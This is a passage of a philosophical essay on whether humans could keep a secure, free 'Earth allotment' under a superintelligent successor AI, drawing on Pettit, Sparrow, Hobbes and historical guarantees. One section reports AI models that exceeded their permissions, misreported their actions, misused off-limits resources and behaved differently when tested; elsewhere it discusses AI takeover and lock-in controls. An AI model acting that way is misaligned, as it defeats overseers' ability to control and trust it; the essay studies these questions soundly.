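Humans could also lose what they need without anyone deciding to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. If AI did all this work, companies and governments would have much less reason to keep people well off. People could lose out this way without any AI plotting against them, even if each system did exactly what its users asked.

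Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay rich, perhaps richer than before, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the second, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that is very wealthy overall. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or use these so much more productively that owners stopped supplying them to humans. Firms might stop making resource-intensive goods that only humans buy. People short of food might still have almost free entertainment, because cognitive work would be cheap.

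The Earth allotment looks like the most comfortable form of relative disempowerment. Whether it would become absolute disempowerment depends on how much humans traded with the AI's economy. If they owned the planet and supplied themselves, the price an AI would pay for copper would not affect them. But they would probably want medicines and machines that only the AI could make, and they might trade land for them. Each trade could benefit the seller, and none would count as the AI withdrawing the allotment, because the owner agreed to it, but the sellers' grandchildren would have less land.

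Neglect would be a danger even without any sales. If the AI supplied spare parts, controlled epidemics and diverted asteroids for two centuries, fewer and fewer people would know how to do these things. If it then lost interest, its help would stop without anyone having decided to harm humans. The annual chance of losing the allotment in this way would probably rise, because each generation would be less able to manage alone.

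This argument rests on incentives and on comparisons with the past, since no society has yet run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues' best comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to answer less to them. An AI that owned the rest of the Solar System would depend even less on its subjects, which weakens Thompson's argument about a rational autocrat. Yet some oil states look after their citizens generously, so a ruler that doesn't need people may still keep them comfortable while giving them little say. These rulers are human and need human soldiers, though, which may limit the comparison with an AI.

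Kulveit and colleagues also think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this kind of loss. It makes no difference to the probability test whether humans fall below the threshold because an AI seized the Earth or because the last working factory closed. A kind AI would have to keep noticing how people were doing, as well as refrain from harming them.

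### What developers can certify

Nobody can examine an AI of the kind that would run the allotment, but developers do report on the dispositions of their current systems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model exceeded its permissions and did not always disclose its actions accurately. OpenAI discovered this before release, so its tests were of some use. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published as the news came out, OpenAI described full, evidence-based arguments for the safety of its systems as an "aspirational north star".

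Its competitor Anthropic goes further, though it gives a verbal rating rather than a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misaligned tendencies that run through all their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that such tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The research organisation METR reviewed this part in October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but the review relied only on the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

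Tests are also an imperfect guide to behaviour outside them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. This is less worrying than the reverse, but the tests still did not measure what the models would do in practice. Newer versions can differ a great deal from older ones. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), one Anthropic model misused off-limits resources in about a quarter of test scenarios, while its most recent successors did so in about one in a hundred. A later version could be worse again. In December, OpenAI warned in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

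These reports concern systems that developers will replace within months, and we cannot use "very unlikely" in the probability test because it is not a number. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that an AI met the limit for a century (about 1 in 2,000 a year), we would need about 6,000 years without a loss. Developers could shorten the wait by watching thousands of copies in simulated worlds, but only if the copies behaved there as they would if they really controlled the Earth.

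### Whether variant A is safe enough, and for how long

A limit of 1 in 2,000 a year, divided equally among changing values, replacement, competition, demand and neglect, allows about 1 in 10,000 a year for each. An AI might meet that standard if it had long ago spread to other stars, had stable values and no serious rivals, and monitored how humans were doing. People born under such an AI could then expect to keep the allotment for life, and variant A would pass the test for each of them.

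At the start, however, nobody would know whether they had an AI like that. If there were a 10 per cent chance that it would take the Earth within a few decades, the chance of keeping the allotment for a century could not be much above 90 per cent, however reliable the other kind of AI was. The case for a kinder AI depends on it retaining some slight concern for people from human writing, and the evidence from present systems is much too weak to put the chance of the bad kind below 5 per cent. So on present evidence, variant A fails the test even for a single century.

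Time would help only in part. Several peaceful centuries would be good evidence against a high risk that stays the same every year, because such a risk would probably have caused harm by then. They would be little evidence against a risk that grows, as it might if the AI found new uses for what it had allotted to humanity.

Over 10,000 years, which is a short time for humanity, the limit is a hundred times lower. The dangers from changes in the AI's values and from its replacement could fall that low if the AI fixed its values and ensured that every successor shared them. But it would then no longer be an AI that might change its mind, and humans would be living in something close to variant B. Neglect would need a separate remedy, because it tends to get worse. As long as the AI's inclinations remain open to change and nothing else protects the allotment, variant A may become safe enough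 for a lifetime, but there is no good reason to expect it to be safe enough for humanity.

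## If the AI were certain to be kind, would anything still be missing?

Variant B passes the probability test by stipulation, so if humans there still lack something, it is because of a power that nobody will ever use. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued for about thirty years that such a power makes people unfree.

### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit calls his theory republicanism, after the Roman republic and its idea of a free citizen. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes a free person as someone whom the law protects in a standard range of choices, regardless of what others want her to do. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes all his life meets no interference, so he would count as free if freedom were simply the absence of interference. Pettit thinks he is plainly unfree, because the law does not protect his choices and he acts only with his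 master's permission.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if she never does. Her power is arbitrary when she can use it as she pleases and nothing forces her to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves understand them. Interference alone is not domination. A tax office takes people's money, but in a well-run democracy it doesn't dominate them, because it can act only under laws that citizens can challenge and vote to change.

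Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". A power over people is controlled if its holder can use it only on terms those people impose. In Simpson's example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks for it. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him, but on his terms. If she kept the key because he had annoyed her, or because she had decided that sobriety was good for him, she would dominate him.

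The control test applies this idea to the power to withdraw the allotment. Lovett and Pettit (2019) report in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that some republicans require the person herself to exercise the control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who make common cause with her, or by well-designed laws. Both groups agree that the control has to hold whatever the stronger party comes to prefer. Variant B fails on both versions, because nothing protects humans except the AI's own good will. Variant C passes, at least as far as the AI is concerned.

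### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. It begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Most people who worry about this try to work out how to make the AI friendly. Sparrow thinks they overlook the power it would have over us, like that of an owner who lets a dog roam the house but can confine it at any time.

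Sparrow considers an AI that interferes with humans only in their own interests, and calls it a benevolent dictator. He then considers one that asks humans what they want and carries out their decisions, like an executive under a legislature. He sees some merit in this, but thinks listening is not enough. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and they have to be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would keep consulting them only because it wanted to.

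Variant B is closest to Sparrow's last case, an AI that we know will never want to turn against us. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions and our ideas about free will and possibility. He still thinks humans would be unfree, because the AI could destroy them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that it would be a genuine agent if we did. Permanently setting the AI's motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might differ from ours.

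An AI that never will want the Earth and an AI that cannot want it are harder to tell apart than this suggests. If an AI is certain to stay kind, something must make that certain, perhaps a design that leaves it unable to want anything else. Pettit thinks that a moral commitment does not stop someone from dominating others, since she could abandon it out of weakness or malice, but that an internal check does if it disables her, as a phobia would. So variant B covers two kinds of AI. One has something like a phobia of taking the Earth, and arguably does not dominate humans at all. The harder case is an AI that is fully able to take the Earth but has a character so steady that it never will.

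*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses Sparks and Jayaram's argument that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, although the people behind them might. If that were true of the successor AI, humans would depend on it as farmers depend on the weather, without being dominated by it. The argument is much more plausible for a program that decides on bank loans than for an AI that runs the Solar System and could change its plans for one of the planets.

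Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the "eyeball test". Citizens of a republic can look each other in the eye, because none of them has to fear or flatter another. Sparrow argues that humans could not do this with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please us, in case it turned on them, and they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Much of this argument does not apply in variant B. If humans know that the AI will never turn on them, they have nothing to fear and nothing to gain from flattery. They would still not be its equals, but Sparrow set out to show that inequality of power is bad, so he can't assume that here and needs some further reason to object to it.

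### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) grants that a friendly superintelligence might dominate us and asks whether that would be so bad. He compares building one to boarding a plane. Most of us accept a small risk of a crash because we will probably arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, we would stay at home without asking about the odds. So if Sparrow is right that even the best outcome is domination, and that is as bad as the hijacking, we already know enough to stop trying to build a superintelligence.

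Luck then puts God in the place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God could interfere in our choices, and we could not control him, overthrow him or meet him as an equal. God is also unable to want anything immoral, yet few people infer that he is not an agent. Sparrow's reasons therefore seem to apply to God too, and anyone who accepts them should want God not to exist. Many people want God to exist, including some who don't believe he does.

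The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who hope that God exists may be hoping for justice or eternal life. They could regret being under his power and still accept it for the sake of those goods. But Luck also has an argument that doesn't depend on religion.

Luck describes two futures. In the first, humans build a friendly superintelligence that can't act against their interests. Its technologies make them decadent and then fearful, and to protect their luxuries they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. Eventually they destroy or dominate all sentient life. The second future begins the same way, except that the AI can act against human interests and stops humans before they attack. The AI dominates humans only in the second future, but Luck thinks that future is clearly better, although not for human interests at the time.

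He concludes that we should want what he calls optimal freedom, rather than maximal freedom. Optimal freedom is as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to. Interference that prevents harm is not always right, because the lost freedom counts too. For example, it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

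For support, Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily would deprive children of care and intimacy, which matter more than the freedom they would gain. She concludes that parents should be able to dominate their children, but in the least dominating way possible. Luck uses the example to show that domination can be permissible, not to claim that humans are like children. He is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

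His argument doesn't fit the Earth allotment well. An AI that acted against human interests whenever that was right might take back the Earth because other minds had a stronger claim to it, so humans would be less secure than in variant B, where the AI never withdraws the allotment for any reason. His two futures also only justify giving the AI the power to stop humans from attacking others. The authorities can stop a parent from burning a child without being able to evict the family at will, and an AI could likewise stop an invasion fleet without being able to take the planet it came from.

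Luck also notes that Pettit himself, after setting out the laws and institutions that a republic needs, wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep them going. Luck concedes that this may be a rhetorical flourish, but thinks it makes sense only if such creatures would be better at running a free state. Luck may be right, but Pettit was imagining incorruptible officials who work within a republic's rules. Citizens who can change the rules are not at the mercy of officials who always follow them, so we can learn little from the remark about an AI that no citizen can control.

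### Security and robustness

Even if the AI's power is objectionable, humans in variant B may still be secure. Herington distinguishes actual security, the chance that a person will keep a good, from robustness, whether she would have it if certain facts were different. A very rich man might have friends who care about him only because of his money. If he is unlikely ever to lose it, their care is secure but not robust, because they would not care about him if he were poor.

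In variant B, humans' hold on the Earth is perfectly secure against the AI but not robust at all, since they would lose it if the AI wanted something else. Conversely, if the AI had no power to take the Earth but a large asteroid was about to hit it, the allotment would be robust against the AI's will but very insecure.

Pettit thinks some goods consist partly in robustness. Friendship, for example, requires that someone would still care for you if you lost your money or became a vegetarian, even if neither ever happens. Herington rejects the inference that security is valuable because friendship, respect and freedom depend on it, arguing that security and robustness are different conditions, though they often go together.

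He adds that redefining security as robustness would not help, because few goods require robustness, and even those need to be robust only against certain changes. For a person to love us, her care must survive changes in her attitude to us, but not every imaginable accident. Pettit values these goods because they protect us from the arbitrary will of others. That explains why humans might object to the AI's power, but not why anyone should want protection from asteroids or disease.

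The same distinction determines how to draw variant B on the height-and-width chart. If width measures security, B looks just like C, so the chart has to show whatever B lacks by something other than width.

### Does only the probability of interference matter?

A rival view of freedom implies that B lacks nothing. As Moen explains, Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her. Defenders can still say that most slaves are unfree, even if their masters happen to be leaving them alone, because the masters will probably interfere at some point. They can also point out that a slave may be free to walk into town and free to insult his master, but not free to do both.

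On this approach, the probability of interference reduces freedom, but its mere possibility does not. *Being Free, Feeling Free* gives the main argument. Even under the rule of law, a rogue police officer, a mugger, a violent spouse or a dictator with nuclear weapons could interfere with any of us. If that possibility made people unfree, everybody would be unfree. In variant B the probability that the AI will interfere is zero, so humans there are exactly as free as in variant C.

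Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans do care about the probability of interference within each scenario, but not about the probability of the scenario itself. They want people to have protection in every scenario, including those in which the stronger party turns hostile, and they want that protection to make interference as improbable as possible.

Let w be the chance that an AI will ever want to take back the Earth, and s the chance that it will succeed if it tries. If it always tries when it wants to, the chance of withdrawal is w × s. Suppose one AI has no chance of wanting the Earth back but would be certain to succeed if it tried, and another has a 1 per cent chance of wanting it back and a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of withdrawal is zero for the first and 0.01 per cent for the second.

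| | Chance of wanting the Earth (w) | Chance of success (s) | Chance of withdrawal (w × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Second AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

The probability test uses the last column and favours the first AI. Republicans look at the chance of success, and favour the second.

Pettit's best argument that freedom depends on more than the probability of interference is about flattery. If only probability mattered, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, since this would make interference less likely. It seems absurd that people could win their freedom this way. But the argument doesn't apply to variant B, where the probability is already zero and flattery can't lower it.

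That leaves our reaction to the kind master, which real cases of slavery may distort. A kind master could die and leave his slaves to a cruel heir, or go bankrupt and have to sell them. The law also treated slaves as property, which was an insult whatever the master did. Variant B has no heirs, creditors or such law. We may also find it hard to believe in the AI's kindness, even when told to assume it. Some people will still feel that the humans are in a servile position, but this feeling supports the control test much less than the same feeling about an actual slave would.

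### Simpson's impossibility argument

Simpson objects to the control test on different grounds, arguing that nobody could pass it. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave depends on the good will of each of those two. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree even if all three are kind, because only their joint good will protects him.

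His realistic example is a young Dalit, a member of India's most oppressed castes, who takes water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he can defend himself against one attacker but not against several. Suppose every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system. They could still change their minds and attack him together, and on Pettit's account their rejection of caste is not enough to make him free.

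Everyone who lives among other people, even a king or a general, is in the Dalit's position. The state protects individuals from each other, but the people must be able to resist the state, or it will dominate them. A people strong enough to resist a state can also overpower any one citizen. Simpson concludes that our freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

Pettit responds by distinguishing actual coalitions from potential ones. I can't close a door at will if I need the help of a colleague who refuses. Simpson thinks Pettit's most plausible reply is therefore that domination is always a relation between two wills. Simpson tests this with a method that Niko Kolodny suggested, in which we imagine that one agent decides to interfere, hold everyone else's will fixed, and see whether the interference happens. If all three masters are kind and one turns hostile, the other two still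 refuse to help, so the slave is safe and, on this view, none of the masters dominates him.

Lovett and Pettit compare a people to shoppers in a boycott, who act together for a limited purpose without forming a single body like a company. The people act as an actual team in elections and public debate. But they restrain a government that goes rogue mainly by the prospect of resisting it, and they would have to come together before they could resist. Critics argue that if merely potential teams have real power, they dominate everyone, and if they have none, the people don't control the state. Lovett and Pettit maintain that republican theory survives Simpson's argument, but their side arguably needs a subtle account of when a crowd counts as able to act.

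We don't need to settle the dispute between Simpson and Pettit to judge the Earth allotment, at least if the successor AI is a single agent. If we change only the AI's will, humans lose the Earth, so by Kolodny's test the AI dominates them. If the AI were thousands of systems that could take the Earth only by acting together, Simpson and Pettit would disagree about variant B just as they do about the villagers.

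Simpson's argument does affect what counts as enough control. If people needed protection against every conceivable coalition, nobody in history would have had enough control. But today's coalitions have to recruit members, and their victims can look for allies. Humans on the allotment would have no one to turn to, so they could have much less control than we do, even though ours is far from complete.

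### When nobody could contest the AI's decisions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a much milder arrangement than the Earth allotment. A superintelligence has authority over a limited field, such as monitoring treaties, and humans may override it, dissolve its role or decline to renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, but finds that it would still dominate people, because a formal right to override it gives them little protection if they cannot use that right in practice.

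He compares it with a central bank, whose experts know more than the politicians who oversee them. The politicians can still see whether inflation is on target and can change the bank's mandate or its leaders. Republicans would reform an institution like this if it dominated people, but there is no particular institution to reform when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

Rost thinks the theory itself needs new work here, because people can contest a decision only if they can tell that it is arbitrary, and Pettit's account assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost acknowledges the objection that a superintelligence is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results under them. So the standards don't rule out everything, but they could still be unfair to an agent far more capable than any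 of those institutions.

He suggests that a theory with a more favourable verdict might replace contestation with structural constraints that prevent arbitrary interference however capable the agent is. Those constraints would turn variant B into variant C. He considers only a single AI and allows that several AIs checking each other might do better. If he is right, humans living beside a superintelligence could hardly satisfy the control test by arguing with it or voting it down, and would need it to lack the power to interfere arbitrarily.

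### Most people already live without much power

Another reply is that humans on the allotment would have no power over their future, but that this would not be new. Hardly anyone today has a noticeable effect on prices, recessions or the direction of technology. A single vote almost never decides an election, and children grow up to believe things their parents don't. Yet most people are reasonably happy with their families, friends, work and hobbies. The descendants of aristocrats have lost nearly all their institutional power, but many of them live better than their ancestors did. So it might make little difference to the median person if AIs made the decisions that bankers and officials make now.

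This is good evidence that people can live well with very little influence on the world. But the control test is about whether somebody can take away what they have. A woman who has never affected any government policy may still own a home that officials can't seize without going to court. She may lose it in a recession, but a recession isn't an agent, and nobody can stop one whenever they like.

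Many people in the past did live under someone's power, and some were content, but that does not prove that they lacked nothing. In the nineteenth century, English and American husbands had wide discretion to use violence or physical restraint against their wives. Lovett and Pettit accept that a wife with a kind husband was better off than one with a cruel husband, but they count both as dominated. The reply is also about individuals. Most humans have little say in what humanity does, but nothing now has power over humanity as a whole, and in variant B something would.

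### Is being unfree a way of not having enough?

If something is wrong with variant B, we can say either that humans there are insecure or that they are secure but unfree. If security means the chance of keeping what one has, they are secure. If Pettit is right about freedom, they are unfree, but people may be unfree in some respect and still have enough. Variant B fails to give people enough only if control over one's life is itself a functioning, with its own threshold.

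Nussbaum's list gives some reason to think something would still be missing, since it includes control over one's environment. On her view, the AI could make humans ten times richer without giving them enough. But if control means deciding things for oneself, such as where to live, whom to marry and how to vote, humans in variant B have as much of it as humans in variant C. Control can also mean the status of being under nobody's power. Functionings include what a person is as well as what she does, so this status could be a functioning, but it would be an unusual one, because two people could differ in it even if their daily lives were identical.

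The threshold for this status is also hard to set. Zero domination is too strict, as Simpson's argument shows. Lovett and Pettit suggest that people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye, with no reason to fear or defer to them because of their power. By that standard, humans who knew they were in variant B might have enough, because the AI's power would give them no such reason. Yet by Pettit's definition, the AI still dominates them. The standard and the definition lead to different conclusions here only because the AI's kindness is certain, whereas the wife of a kind husband always has some reason to be careful, since he may change.

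To judge how much the status matters, suppose humans in variant B could move to a planet that nobody could ever take from them, but where one person in fifty would not have enough to eat. If control had a threshold as important as the one for food, staying would leave everyone short of something essential, while moving would leave only 2 per cent short. Yet many of us would stay, or at least would not blame anyone who did. So for individual people, the lack of control in variant B is probably a loss, but not one that puts them below the threshold.

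Humanity's claim is harder to dismiss, because having enough as a species includes being able to run its own affairs. Humans in variant B govern themselves on Earth without interruption, but only because the AI allows it. Colonies have fought for independence without first establishing that it would make them richer, which suggests that peoples value the status of governing themselves, and not only the good government it might bring. But no empire was certain to be kind, so we cannot tell how many colonies would have fought one that was.

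## What could stop a stronger party from taking the allotment back?

An AI could promise never to take the Earth back so that humans would feel secure, but Thomas Hobbes gave a reason to think that such a promise would not bind it. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, is not subject to its own laws because it can repeal any it finds troublesome. He writes that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", because someone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free.

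Other arguments in the chapter weaken the case for the allotment further. Hobbes says long-standing custom protects no one, because it is law only while the sovereign tolerates it. He thinks the sovereign must appoint the judges, since a judge who could read the law against the sovereign's intention would become the lawmaker. He also argues that when a conqueror lets a defeated people keep their old laws, those laws hold by the conqueror's authority. On this view, a constitution that humans wrote for themselves on the allotment would be the AI's law, because the AI could abolish it and had chosen not to.

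Hobbes's argument rests on the premise that "he that can bind, can release". This is true of promises and laws, but not of everything people do to bind themselves. Someone who sells a house cannot get it back by changing his mind, and someone who throws away the only key to a safe cannot open it the next day. An AI could likewise bind itself by giving away or destroying some of its power. The security of a guarantee therefore depends on who could undo it. Two American promises, one to Native American tribes and one to the residents of Alaska, differed greatly in this respect.

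### A treaty and an oil fund

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) concerned an 1867 treaty in which the United States set aside a reservation, in what is now Oklahoma, for the Kiowa and Comanche. The Apache later joined them. *Lone Wolf v Hitchcock*, a page for history teachers, quotes the treaty's guarantee of "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". Under article 12, no later treaty giving up any of the shared land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men living there signed it.

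In 1892 government commissioners asked the tribes to give up the reservation. Each member would keep a plot, and the government would pay $2 million for the rest, an estimated 2,150,000 acres of farming and grazing land. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, tribal leaders were determined not to sell, and one commissioner reminded them that "Congress has full control of you". The tribes later complained that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre, when the real price was about $1.

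The commissioners collected 456 signatures. The government's local agent certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 more than enough. But in 1899 the Secretary of the Interior told the Senate that a payment roll from 1893 listed 639 men aged 21 or over, so the agreement was 23 signatures short, or 87 short if adulthood began at 18. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains entry *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* adds that some signatures were forgeries.

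The Senate did not pass the bill that year. In 1900 Congress enacted a changed version of the agreement, which the tribes had not approved, in a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in 1901. While his appeal was pending, the President opened the land to settlers.

The Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty, without deciding whether enough men had signed or whether the interpreters had lied. It said that courts had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, and that if Congress had injured the tribes, they should appeal to Congress. The judges described the tribes as wards of the nation, whose weakness gave the government a duty to protect them and therefore power over them. They argued that a binding consent rule might stop Congress from acting for the tribes in an emergency. An AI could give the same reason, perhaps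 sincerely, for keeping the power to withdraw the Earth allotment.

This is close to what Hobbes would have predicted. One government made the promise, counted the signatures, decided what the promise meant and judged the complaint. The consent rule did not save the land, though it may have had some effect, since eight years passed between the agreement and the law, and the missing signatures came up in the Senate.

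Alaska's oil fund has a more mixed history, which the Alaska Supreme Court described in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and other income from mineral leases. The state may invest the fund's principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. Since 1982 the state has used some of the fund's income to pay residents a yearly dividend.

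In 2016 the Alaska legislature approved about $1.362 billion for the dividend, following a formula that had been in an ordinary statute for over three decades. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, leaving $695.65 million, or $1,022 a person. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but it never held the vote.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the income to dividends permanently, with no yearly decision for a governor to veto. Alaska's constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The judges ruled against the legislators, reading the amendment as an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out of it. The Alaska Department of Law, which had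 defended the state, took the ruling to mean that the legislature's own cut in 2017 was constitutional too.

So the dividend was halved while the principal remained protected. The governor could cut the dividend alone, subject to an override, but could not touch the principal without the voters' approval. The long record of payments did not prevent the cut. Even 34 years without a cut would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the annual chance of one was below about 8 per cent.

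The people of Alaska could amend their constitution and spend the principal, so Hobbes might reply that they are still not bound. But the fund is meant to benefit them, so their power to spend it does not make it fail the control test. The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had no such control over Congress.

The case also shows that control over a good does not make it secure, because Alaskans elected the governor who halved their dividend. It also matters what a guarantee covers. In the Earth allotment, the planet is like the principal, while medicines, spare parts and protection from asteroids are like the dividend. If a guarantee covered only the planet, the AI could still decide every year whether to supply the rest.

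Guarantees for the allotment can work in five main ways. They can fix the AI's goals in place, get others to enforce humans' rights, divide power among several AIs, leave humans able to resist, or give humans the time and means to live without the AI.

### Fixing what the AI wants

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that once AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as humans, it will be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

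Past governments changed because leaders died, foreigners invaded, soldiers changed sides or new technologies favoured new values. Software does not age, and an institution run on software could keep copies of everything in many places and would not need human soldiers. Digital error correction could preserve a record of its values almost perfectly.

The harder problem is that an AI has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could store the AI's original version and start fresh copies of it whenever an important decision came up. It could brief the copies in different ways and let them discuss the decision. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more, and the institution could frequently reset the systems that did ordinary work.

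They also suggest majority votes to remove random errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving the withdrawal of the Earth allotment. If five copies err independently, the chance that most are wrong is only about 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a flaw that makes them all wrong, the risk is at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how many copies vote.

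Finnveden and colleagues claim that the institution could remain stable for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and it were strong enough that nobody could challenge it. Their claim also requires a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, but only for AI of roughly human ability. They regard their arguments about storing values and defending the institution as solid. They are less sure about preventing drift, because they cannot rule out every source of it.

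They do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, which is the situation in the Earth allotment. Some of the argument still applies, since an AI in control could copy itself and correct its errors whatever its values were. But it would be preserving its own values, which humans would not have chosen.

The institution could also survive when humans did not. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI civilisation could use nuclear power or stored energy to survive an asteroid impact that blocked out the Sun for years. People on Earth would still need to eat, so the AI's fixed aim would have to be to keep humans above the sufficiency threshold, not only to leave the Earth alone.

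If the AI had the right aim and did not drift seriously, the annual chance of withdrawal could be extremely low, perhaps below the limit of about 1 in 200,000 needed for a 95 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The allotment could then pass the probability test and still fail the control test, because humans would be relying entirely on what the AI wanted. Finnveden and colleagues compare two definitions of lock-in that differ in much the same way. They define it by how much uncertainty about the future has disappeared, while the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a state in which important features of the future are almost impossible to change, which depends on who is able to do what.

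An institution can be stable against everything except certain sources of change, such as democratic votes. An AI whose fixed aim was to do whatever humans voted for on matters concerning Earth would seem to leave humans in control. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution might aim to keep its power, obey a population and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If people decided to replace it, it would have to give up one of these aims.

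Humans would have some control only if the AI gave up its power. Even then, their votes would count only because the AI was built to respect them. On Pettit's account, this would be enough only if the AI could not ignore a vote.

### Rights that others enforce

People usually protect what they own with a legal title and a court that can enforce it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann apply this to a world in which AI outcompetes human labour. They argue that people whose skills had become worthless would need capital to have anything to trade, and that capital would earn high returns in an economy that grew extremely fast.

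Most people have little capital, and taking capital from its present owners would be unpopular. So Peterson and colleagues revive an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1986. On a chosen "Inheritance Day", everyone alive would receive an equal share of all unclaimed resources in space. The shares would be permanent and tradeable. Since hardly anyone has experience of managing such wealth, Peterson and colleagues would put most of it in trust and release it gradually. They admit that nobody has worked out what counts as an equal share.

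Such rights might give humans much more than the Earth allotment does. But the successor AI already controls everything beyond Earth, so Inheritance Day would have to come before the AI took over, and the rights would have value afterwards only if the AI respected them. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on "active shields" to protect owners from theft and aggression. Peterson and colleagues describe these as a defence network that would watch for attacks, have parts that monitor each other, and hold an effective monopoly of force. Unless humans controlled this network, they would have no defence against it.

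A better reason for optimism is that AIs might want reliable property rights in their dealings with each other, and might uphold human titles to avoid weakening the system. *Lone Wolf* is evidence against relying on this. The United States had a working system of private property in 1900, and settlers could soon own the land that the tribes had lost. The government made an exception for the tribes, whom it regarded as dependent wards, and this did not stop others from trusting their own titles.

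A rule can also fail because nearly everyone who upholds it agrees to break it. Peterson and colleagues give an example from Ethereum, a network that runs programs on many computers so that no single participant can alter the results. Its principle was that "code is law". When hackers exploited a bug in one program to take about $60 million, participants changed the software to create a version of the network in which the theft had not happened. They did this to help the victims, but Peterson and colleagues call it a terrible precedent because it showed that the rules depended on participants' continued agreement.

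Tradeable rights raise a further problem for humanity's claim to persist. People alive on Inheritance Day could sell their shares, and those born later would receive only what their parents or others passed on. Requiring three-quarters of humans to consent to any sale of land would protect later generations better, but it would make each person's property less useful to her.

How well a legal guarantee does on the probability and control tests depends on who enforces it. If humans have a right to call on the enforcers, and the enforcers need human support, nobody can withdraw the allotment at will. If the enforcers are other AIs that could ignore human complaints without consequences, humans still depend on good will, but from several AIs instead of one.

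### Several AIs that check each other

Peterson and colleagues recommend dividing power so that no AI can take the Earth if the others object, rather than building a single system that wants the right things. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers set institutions against each other. This makes government slower and less efficient, but Peterson and colleagues think avoiding tyranny is worth it. They say the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years.

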